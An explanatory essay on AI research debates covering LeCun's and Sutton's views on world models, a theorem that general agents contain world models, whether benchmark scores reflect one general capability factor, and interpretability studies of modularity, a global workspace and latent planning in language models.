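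Cao wants people to design some of the machinery of thought, so he openly rejects Sutton's bitter lesson. LeCun's position is between Cao's and Sutton's. People choose his modules and the connections between them, but training fills in most of the contents. Sutton also accepts that an agent has parts. He told Patel that it needs perception, a rule for choosing actions, an estimate of future reward and a model of the world, which correspond quite closely to four of LeCun's modules. Sutton and LeCun therefore both reject a single undivided predictor, and they mostly disagree about what the parts should learn from.

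LeCun argues that observation gives a system much more information to learn from than reward does. In a slide from a talk, LeCun (2022) estimated that pure reinforcement learning provides a few bits for some samples, while predicting missing parts of a video provides millions of bits per sample. He compared reward to the cherry on a cake and prediction from observation to the cake. In V-JEPA 2, the summary of one frame contains 360,448 numbers to predict, whereas a reward is a single number.

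But most of those bits may be useless. LeCun designed JEPA to discard unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves, so he can't count every pixel as useful information. An agent can learn from one reward which detail mattered, although it may need many trials to do so. The robot arm also needed 62 hours of recorded actions before it could use what it had learned from a million hours of video. Observation seems an easy way to learn what usually happens, but an agent has to act to learn what it can change.

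They also seem to disagree about what should drive behaviour. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (Wollowski, 2024), a summary of LeCun's 2022 paper of the same name, quotes his aim of behaviour driven by "intrinsic objectives" rather than external rewards. But LeCun's agent minimises discomfort, which is mathematically the same as maximising a reward equal to negative discomfort. The practical difference is that the agent contains its own cost function and can apply it to imagined states. This hard-wired cost function has the boat-racing problem too, because someone has to decide what counts as discomfort.

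### Must a capable agent have a world model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine could simply react to it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that this can't work for a certain kind of general agent. They define a world model as a set of estimates, $\hat p$, of the true probability, $p$, that each action leads from each state to each possible next state.

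The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, has at least two possible actions and doesn't choose at random. The agent must be able to pursue goals made up of as many as $n$ steps in order, and combinations such as "fix the machine or fetch an engineer". For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Someone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out the probabilities with an error of at most

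$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door that opens 70 per cent of the time. It can succeed either by opening the door at most $k$ times in ten pushes or more than $k$ times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. A perfect agent will choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is 6 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 7. From this switch, we can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten, even if nothing inside the robot looks like a model of a door.

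If the true probability is one half and the agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,001 steps. But for an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the limit at 101 steps is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself, so a capable agent may have learned nothing about a rare accident. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

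They tested a version of the method in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model's average error still fell as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. It also showed that it is enough for an agent to succeed at goals with only two alternatives. For agents that act at random, the proof requires $\delta$ below one half.

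LeCun's supporters can cite the theorem to argue that if every general agent has to learn a world model anyway, developers may as well train one directly, and then they can also inspect it and plan with it. Richens and colleagues also make this argument. But believers in scaling can cite the theorem too, because it applies to any design. If training on enough tasks produces a capable agent, that agent will contain a world model without anyone having built a module for it. Oh calls such a model implicit, as opposed to an explicit one that a planner can run forward step by step. Sutton can point out that some environments are too complex to model in advance, and Richens and colleagues expect agents in such environments to need some learning on the spot.

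The theorem can't settle the dispute because it assumes an agent that can already meet a wide range of goals. It shows what such an agent must know, but not which kind of training will produce one. It also shows only that the agent's behaviour contains this information, which the agent might not use to plan. Experiments with the board game Othello and with street directions give conflicting evidence on the separate question of whether real networks acquire world models.

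### Unproven at scale

An obvious objection to these designs is that none has come close to a large language model's range of abilities. LeCun partly concedes this. *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* (The News International) quotes him as saying that language models are becoming "really good at generating code", though he denies that this will lead to human-level intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling them a dead end in July 2026.

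Supporters can answer that the comparison is premature. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey builds world models, told the publication Transformer that current general-purpose ones are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, the small predecessor of GPT-3. There are some signs that they improve in the same way. Assran and colleagues raised average accuracy on six image and video tests by 4 points, to 88.2 per cent, by using eleven times as many videos, a network more than three times as large, longer training, and sharper, longer clips. This shows that the encoder gets better at recognising things, but the team didn't test whether a larger encoder improves planning. Suitable data is also scarcer than text, and some companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

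On 1 September, Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs announced *Atlas* (2026), a rival to LeCun's design. It is a generative model trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D scenes. It can produce up to a minute of video with precise camera control and reconstruct a real place from a few photographs. World Labs reports that Atlas improves with more computation and expects this to continue. If it does, predicting raw data may be less wasteful than LeCun thinks. But World Labs has itself criticised interactive video models, including one of its own, for showing "what a viewer would see, not what is", and a convincing minute of video doesn't test whether an agent can plan with the model.

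Progress is also hard to compare because companies use the term "world model" for different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (October 2026) lists models that predict how a system changes, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. LeBrun predicted in March that every company would soon call itself a world model company to raise money.

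Language models may also incorporate the best parts of rival designs. Their developers already use reinforcement learning, and Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder to a language model so that the combined system could answer questions about videos. If such a combination worked, it would support LeCun and Sutton's views about what language models lacked, but not their view that researchers need to start again. As Transformer points out, language models might reach some threshold of general intelligence before any alternative is ready, especially if they help to develop their own successors.

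## Do AI test scores reduce to one number?

The arguments for a single scale and for ability profiles both depend on how strongly abilities correlate in machines. Researchers can now measure this with methods psychologists developed for people, because hundreds of language models have scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems).

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number for its general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the statistics behind it. They predict the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ with the formula

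$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

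A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores, so nobody has to decide which benchmarks are hard. The scores don't determine the scale, though. For example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets freezing water at 0 and boiling water at 100. A capability of 150 is meaningful only in terms of its distance from other models' values.

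Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 140, one with a gentle slope and one with a steep slope.

| Model's capability | Predicted score, slope 0.1 | Predicted score, slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 5% |
| 150 | 73% | 95% |
| 160 | 88% | 99.8% |

Scores on the steep benchmark differ greatly between the first two models but barely between the second and third. A single benchmark therefore soon stops being useful. The index avoids this problem by linking benchmarks through the models they have in common. An old model may have taken only easy tests and a new one only hard tests, but if other models took both kinds, the formula can place all of them on one scale. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of a complete table.

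The formula assumes that one number is enough, so the existence of the index isn't evidence for that assumption. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose it for simplicity. The evidence is how well the formula fits the scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81 per cent of the differences between models.

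The index also predicts a measure that it doesn't include. METR, which tests AI agents, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time people would need for it. The index explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of these times, compared with a median of 62 per cent for individual benchmarks. This is good evidence that combining benchmark scores removes some of their noise. But both the index and the task times have risen steeply over the years, so they would correlate even if they were largely unrelated.

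### The evidence for one dimension

Epoch AI did a simpler check that doesn't assume the formula. It took benchmarks for which every pair had at least five models in common, and compared how each pair ranked those models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. If mathematics, coding and reasoning were largely separate abilities in these models, the correlation between different kinds of benchmark should have been much lower than the correlation between benchmarks of the same kind.

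Principal component analysis finds the weighted total of the benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variance between models as possible, then a second total for what is left over, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first total, called the first component, accounts for about half the variance. The benchmarks that contribute most all have positive weights of similar size, so the component is close to a plain average.

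*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports even higher figures from a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, on which one organisation had tested every model in the same way. Twelve benchmarks had complete scores for 96 configurations, so Zhu did not have to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, as Epoch AI had. Some configurations were the same model with different settings for how long it should reason. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, the average correlation was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variance.

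These figures are higher than those for people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) made an early comparison, using 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, against 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, against 40 to 50 per cent for people. Part of the difference came from the tests. Many had hundreds of questions or more, which makes scores more reliable, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac therefore did not call their factor "artificial general intelligence" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or only accumulated knowledge and skill.

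### The evidence for more than one

Epoch AI's second principal component is much smaller than the first and only borderline statistically significant. Models that score high on it are good at using computers and working through long tasks, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

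Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their formula's errors. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The two analyses draw on the same collection of scores, so they don't confirm each other independently. But the pattern is less likely to be noise because it fits what people generally believe about Anthropic's priorities.

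Earlier work found more than one dimension among much weaker models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and identified three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting raw text. The statistical model fitted poorly, as expected with so few language models, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

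The number of dimensions needed also depends on what they are used for. Zhu compared a structural test, which checks whether a group of benchmarks forms a factor of its own, with a predictive test, which predicts a hidden benchmark's scores from the other eleven. One factor was enough in the structural test, where even four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use didn't form a separate group. In the predictive test, three factors did better than one, reducing the average squared error on those four benchmarks by about 4 per cent of the variance in their scores. This held for the linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate, but methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result. A second or third dimension therefore seems to add a little information about current models.

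A single scale is much harder to defend when people are compared with models. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles that defeat many models, but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions that many models answer well. No single ranking of people and models fits both results. In September 2026, researchers therefore extended the Epoch index to four axes, which they named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. They included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, alongside the models.

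The four-axis version predicted left-out scores far better than a single axis, by about 1,000 points on the researchers' measure of predictive accuracy, with a margin of error of 33. But only 6 per cent of their table was filled in, and repeated runs of the program found different sets of axes unless the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary adults at everything and that each new model in a series probably improves on the last. These assumptions accounted for only about 107 points of the gain. Most of the evidence that one axis is too few therefore doesn't depend on them, though identifying the four axes does.

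Even with the assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. The best models had probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence in those six runs, but not in the other four. The legacy axis also partly reflects timing, because the benchmarks that define it most clearly are old, and nobody has run them on recent models. Since the comparison included people, it doesn't show how many axes the models alone would need.

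Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models for extended reasoning. The later group contained only four models, so even unrelated scores could easily give a first component of that size, and Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor. Zhu's 79 per cent, from a much larger and more recent sample, gives no sign of a sharp general fall, although it comes from different benchmarks.

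### Two planning abilities

An average can also hide a weakness that matters for active intelligence. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,040 planning problems of eight kinds and found that two abilities explained the models' answers better than one.

Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities, which a delivery problem can illustrate. Operational reasoning covers questions such as whether a van can load a parcel now and where everything will be after the next move. Structural enumeration covers questions about all the possible sequences of moves, such as whether the parcel can reach the island at all and whether every successful route must cross the same bridge.

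In the version that fitted best, a model needs both abilities to solve a problem:

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\times\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2).$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the model's two abilities, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the problem's demands on them. A model with a 90 per cent chance of meeting the first demand and a 20 per cent chance of meeting the second will solve the problem 18 per cent of the time. Raising the first chance to 99 per cent increases this only to about 20 per cent. Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other, but it fitted barely better than one with a single ability.

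Larger models were much better at operational reasoning (estimated effect of size 4.34) but not at structural enumeration (0.07). Two other changes also improved operational reasoning but not structural enumeration: letting models reason step by step before answering, and giving them a harness with files for recording which possibilities they had already explored.

To find out what was missing, the team gave a model with 27 billion parameters a complete, correct list of the reachable situations. Its accuracy on questions about whether a goal could be reached rose from 57 to 70 per cent. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, mostly because it described the problem wrongly in the program. Across all eight kinds of problem, it answered correctly whenever its program produced a correct list.

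The two abilities are less separate than this suggests. A general-purpose memory aid helped with questions about what every successful plan must include, but the complete list didn't. Assuming two abilities instead of one also raised accuracy in predicting left-out answers only slightly, from 84.7 to 86.1 per cent. The most important limit is that none of the models had more than 27 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues tested no leading commercial system and accept that larger models might behave differently.

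Still, the result is a problem for the view that every part of planning improves steadily with size. In this range, a rising average would have hidden an ability that wasn't improving at all. The result is less of a problem for the broad reading of scaling, which allows a harness, because ordinary search programs can reliably list possibilities when given a correct description of the problem.

### Newer and larger models improve at everything

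High correlations between benchmarks may partly reflect the range of models in the sample. Suppose two skills are uncorrelated among models of the same generation, but the average score on each rises from 30 per cent in the older generation to 70 per cent in the newer one. If scores within each generation have a standard deviation of 10 points, the two skills will correlate at 0.8 in a sample drawn equally from both generations. An analysis of the pooled scores would find a strong general factor, even though a model's score on one skill would not help predict its score on the other within either generation.

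Epoch AI warns that some of its own correlations compare models released years apart. Zhu measured the effect of release date in the July 2026 data and found that it accounted for about half of the variation in the strongest factor. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5 per cent to about 60 per cent. Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 percentage points, and the actual fall was 14.9.

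Differences in model size also explain some of the correlation between test scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used scores for 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the effect of size. A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. His own model, which included size, gave two large factors, which accounted for 41 and 36 per cent, and a smaller one, which accounted for 14 per cent. Kearns concluded that the general factor is best understood as a stand-in for size.

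His evidence doesn't quite support that. His model also treated the scores differently, allowing for lucky guesses and for the way scores flatten out near the top and bottom of the scale. When he made this change but left size out, the dominant factor split in much the same way, so the split can't be due to size alone. A correlation of 0.48 is also about what psychologists find between mental tests in people, and they treat such correlations as the main evidence for g.

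It isn't obvious that researchers should adjust for date or size. If bigger networks and better training raise one general ability, and that ability improves everything, then removing their effect also removes what the index is supposed to measure. Zhu makes the same point about date, which reflects real progress as well as the passing of time. The adjusted figures show that models of the same age or size still differ in a fairly general way, but not why newer models are better at so many things.

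### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise or lower that ability, so raising it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that developers must improve separately. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers invest in all of these abilities at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

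The history of AI has examples of each. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text, yet they outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks. Claude's profile is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks for particular industries is probably better evidence, since they would have less reason to buy these tasks if any good training improved everything. But they might still buy them if each one helped with many others.

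The answer matters for the claim that scaling is enough. Progress could continue in either world, as long as developers have enough money, data and computation. In a deep world, though, a model that got better at programming and mathematics should also get better at seeking information or keeping a goal, even without being trained to. In a contingent world, each ability would improve only if developers worked on it.

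### One factor from six skills

A strong general factor (g) in AI test scores wouldn't show that the scores have a single underlying cause, even if models' release dates and sizes had no effect on it. Krakauer points out that Thomson's sampling model, the mutualism of van der Maas and colleagues, and the process overlap theory of Kovacs and Conway all accept g as a statistical pattern but deny that it has a single cause.

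A small version of Thomson's model shows how this can happen. Suppose six skills vary independently, and by the same amount, from one AI model to another. Each of four benchmarks draws on three of these skills, and an AI model's score on a benchmark is the sum of its levels on those three. Thomson drew the skills at random, but here they are spread evenly across the benchmarks to keep the arithmetic simple.

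| Benchmark | Skills it draws on |
|---|---|
| Coding | 1, 2, 3 |
| Mathematics | 1, 4, 5 |
| Science questions | 2, 4, 6 |
| Planning | 3, 5, 6 |

Any two benchmarks share exactly one of their three skills, so every pair correlates at 1/3. The first principal component is simply the total of the four scores, and its share of the variance is

$$\frac{1 + 3\times\tfrac{1}{3}}{4} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Epoch AI found about that share in real benchmark scores. But there is no general ability here, and each skill contributes to at most two of the four benchmarks. A single general ability with a loading of about 0.58 on each benchmark would produce exactly the same correlations.

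The other two theories could also apply to language models. Mutualism would apply if learning to program helped a network with step-by-step mathematics and learning mathematics helped it with programming, because the two skills would then improve together. Process overlap would apply if nearly every benchmark required a model to follow instructions and keep track of a long problem. A model that was poor at either would then do badly on nearly all of them, however good its specialised skills were. Someone who thinks that intelligence is an organisation of parts can therefore accept the Epoch index as a summary of scores.

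### What would separate the two worlds

The benchmarks may also be too much alike. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to. A mathematics benchmark may lack it if, for example, its questions leaked into the training data and models remember the answers. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, in which only 53.4 per cent came with any evidence of construct validity. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten common benchmarks. It treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing, and proposes tests of more basic mental abilities.

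Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, with questions no model has seen, and checking whether its scores follow general capability. In a deep world they should, even though no developer has worked on the task, while in a contingent world there would be no reason to expect this. The relationship would have to hold among models of about the same age and size, so that neither factor explains it.

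Finding such a benchmark is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks would be unusual for a model. The well-known benchmarks may also be a biased sample, since a test tends to attract more attention when the best models do badly on it than when they do as well as expected. A collection of famous failures would make the world look more contingent than it is. Researchers could reduce this bias by choosing the tasks before seeing any results and publishing every result.

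A developer could test the idea more directly by training a copy of a model on coding alone and measuring what else improved. In a deep world, coding practice would raise the general ability, so scores for mathematics, science and planning would rise too, whereas in a fully contingent world only coding would improve. In the example with six skills, raising each of the three coding skills by one point would add three points to the coding score and one point to each of the other scores.

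## Do specialised parts and planning arise from training alone?

Test scores can't settle whether a mind has separate parts, because overlapping skills and a single general ability can produce the same correlations. With language models, researchers can also look inside the network and alter it. If training produces organised parts that nobody designed, the view that intelligence is an organisation of parts and the view that scaling can build it could both be right.

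### How to test for a part

A language model passes text through a series of layers. Each layer computes long lists of numbers for every token, and researchers call each place in these lists a unit or neuron. A unit that is active whenever the model does arithmetic may still contribute nothing to the answer. A kitchen light is on whenever someone cooks in the evening, but switching it off doesn't stop the oven. Researchers therefore test for a part in four steps:

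1. They run the model on two sets of inputs that differ in one respect, and select the units whose activity differs most.
2. They remove those units, either by setting their activity to zero or by replacing it with activity from a different input.
3. They measure which abilities decline and which don't.
4. They repeat the removal with randomly chosen units as a control. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), which covers 16 models, adds a second control, the units that are least active during the task.

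Removing a unit by setting it to zero may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from that unfamiliar state rather than from the loss of the unit.

### Language units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the comparison neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and picked the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to the sentences compared with the non-words. In a model with eight billion parameters, that is about 1,300 of 131,000 units.

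Removing these units did severe damage. Before the removal, the models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Afterwards, one model just repeated the word "fool", though it still completed the sentence sensibly when the team removed the same number of random units instead. Across ten models, removing even 0.125 per cent of the units clearly lowered scores on language tests, while removing random units hardly affected them.

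The method worked less well for reasoning. The team compared hard and easy arithmetic to look for a counterpart of the brain's multiple-demand network. They also compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, to look for units specialised for reasoning about other minds. Only three of ten models showed the expected pattern for mathematics, and only four for false beliefs. None of the ten had more than 13 billion parameters, and the team used a single benchmark for each ability, so larger models or better comparisons might still reveal such units.

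The models also differed clearly from the brain. Some people who have lost most of their grammar can still do sums, but a model without its language units couldn't do any task given in words. Text is the model's only input, so part of what these units do is process the input that its other abilities need.

### Do reasoning units separate from language units?

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used pairs of almost identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron they calculated

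$$(z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times \text{gradient}.$$

Here $z$ is the neuron's activity on each problem, and the gradient measures how much a small change in that activity would shift the model's preference between the two answers. If the activity is 3 on one problem and 1 on the other, and the gradient is 0.5, the neuron's estimated contribution is 1. A neuron with the same activity on both problems has an estimated contribution of zero, even if that activity is high.

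The team did this for 46 tasks in four domains and selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent between tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent between tasks in different domains. A program that grouped the tasks by these overlaps alone largely recovered the four domains. The team then disabled one task's neurons by replacing their activity with that from the alternative problem, and tested the model on each of the other tasks.

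| Domain of the disabled neurons | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average falls were 25.9 per cent within a domain and 2.5 per cent across domains. But formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks and accounts for 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain. If the four domains counted equally, the within-domain average would be about 19 per cent. The evidence for a specialised group of social neurons is weaker than the overall figure suggests.

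Chance is unlikely to explain these results, because Han and colleagues tested all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks instead of picking out extreme cases, and found similar patterns in all six models.

Language neurons had little effect on other tasks, while removing language units in the earlier study ruined performance across tasks. The results probably differ because the two methods find different things. The earlier study compared sentences with non-words, which finds units that a model needs to process any sentence. Comparing "these" with "this" finds neurons that help it choose between "men" and "man", so a model without them can get plurals wrong but still understand a question about physics.

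For comparison, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks. They found a division between language and everything else, but none between kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the separate groups in the larger models reflect more than differences in vocabulary between, say, physical and social problems. It is much weaker evidence that size causes the separation, because GPT-2 also differs from the other models in its training data and methods. All six larger models had extra training to follow instructions, so the study doesn't directly test pretraining alone, although Han and colleagues cite work in which such training left the underlying circuits largely unchanged.

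Training doesn't reward these models for using few neurons, so they can't have specialised to save energy, as some neuroscientists think the brain did. Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation prevents interference, in which learning about one subject disturbs what the network has learned about another. Minsky expected this problem to defeat large single networks. If Han and colleagues are right, he identified a real problem but underestimated how well training could solve it. However, they didn't test their explanation, which they could have done, for example, by comparing networks that learn one kind of task with networks that learn many.

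The findings also cover only one of the two features that define a module. The neurons do specialised jobs, but the study didn't measure how much information the groups exchange. The groups lie mostly in the same layers, and even two tasks in the same domain mostly depend on different neurons.

### Signs of a shared workspace

Specialised parts need a way to share their results. According to global workspace theory, the brain does this by broadcasting a few selected messages to many processes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models.

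Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a pattern of activity for each token in the model's vocabulary. On average over a thousand texts, strengthening the pattern makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. The strongest patterns at any moment therefore give a list of words the model could say but may never say.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such replacements led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give the answer that matched the new pattern 70 per cent of the time.

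The team tested for broadcasting by replacing "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same replacement gave the correct answer for China each time, so several processes must have used the same pattern. But of 192 replacements involving countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 worked, rising to 101 at double strength. Replacements worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

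Other processes don't seem to need these patterns. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Suppressing the ten strongest patterns at each token also left simple classification almost intact, but at the highest setting it reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Performance on mathematics fell less if the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

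The patterns have some of the structure the theory predicts. They carry meaningful content only in layers between roughly 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the network. About 25 are active at once, and they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activity. They also connect to components in earlier and later layers more widely than other patterns do, as a common format for messages should.

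Other features of the theory are missing. The brain's workspace sends messages back to the processes that compete to fill it, whereas activity in these models moves once through the layers for each token. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate input processors and give no evidence that the activity outside the workspace consists of self-contained modules. The two studies also don't show that Han's groups of neurons are specialists that exchange information through this workspace, because they used different models and neither traced a message from one group to another.

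The lens also has a built-in bias towards patterns related to what the model might say, and it finds only concepts that fit into one token. It could therefore miss a part of the workspace that uses another format. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

Researchers outside Anthropic have begun to examine the work. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired the paper, discussed it with Anthropic's researchers. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that Anthropic revised the paper over several rounds of discussion, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but the main results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

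### A board and a map

A network could have specialised parts and a workspace without a coherent picture of the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by turning them over. They gave it only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. They then trained a second program to read the state of all 64 squares from the network's activity, and this program was wrong about fewer than 2 per cent of the squares.

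To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activity to represent one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions mostly changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that position. So training on move lists had given the network an internal board that it used to predict moves.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024 with taxi routes in Manhattan. Networks trained on turn-by-turn directions proposed a legal next turn almost every time and usually reached the destination. But the street map the team reconstructed from one network's directions contained streets that don't exist, some running across several blocks at impossible angles.

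The networks also failed a simple test of coherence. If two routes to the same destination pass through the same junction, the same directions should be valid from there on, but the networks often treated the two cases differently. When the researchers forced a detour at about one turn in a hundred, the success rate of a network trained on shortest routes fell from almost 100 per cent to about two thirds. A network trained on random routes performed much better, perhaps because shortest routes contain few examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

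Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to meet a wide enough range of goals must have an accurate world model. The taxi result is consistent with this, because a network that gets lost after a detour can't meet such a range of goals. Its near-perfect scores on ordinary routes weren't evidence of such a general ability. The random routes suggest that more varied data can help, as believers in scaling would expect, but they also show that a network can have a low error on familiar data and still have an incoherent map.

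### Planning to say "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, asked whether language models plan ahead without writing a plan down. They wanted a stricter test than earlier studies, which often counted a model as planning if researchers could predict a later word from its current activity. A program that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test without planning anything, because its output is perfectly predictable.

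The paper sets two conditions for planning. First, the model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept later (forward planning). Second, the same representation must also cause the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin might cause the last word, but the model doesn't need it to choose "is", so the sentence doesn't meet the second condition.

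A better test is to have a model complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the model can choose "an" only if it has already selected a word that starts with a vowel. Hanna and Ameisen tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. Those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion did progressively better, but only the one with 14 billion chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

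The smaller models sometimes failed even when they could determine the coming word. In a second task, five dogs are present and four leave. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate that one was left, yet they produced sentences like "there are 1 dog".

To find the mechanism, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, extra networks that translate a layer's activity into features, each ideally standing for one concept. In the largest model, a feature for "accountant" was already active at the word "is" and strengthened other features that favour "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying its planning features by five greatly improved the result, while boosting random features didn't help.

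This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Far fewer planning features were active when they failed than when they succeeded. When "a" was correct, the planning features made almost no difference, since the models would usually have chosen "a" anyway.

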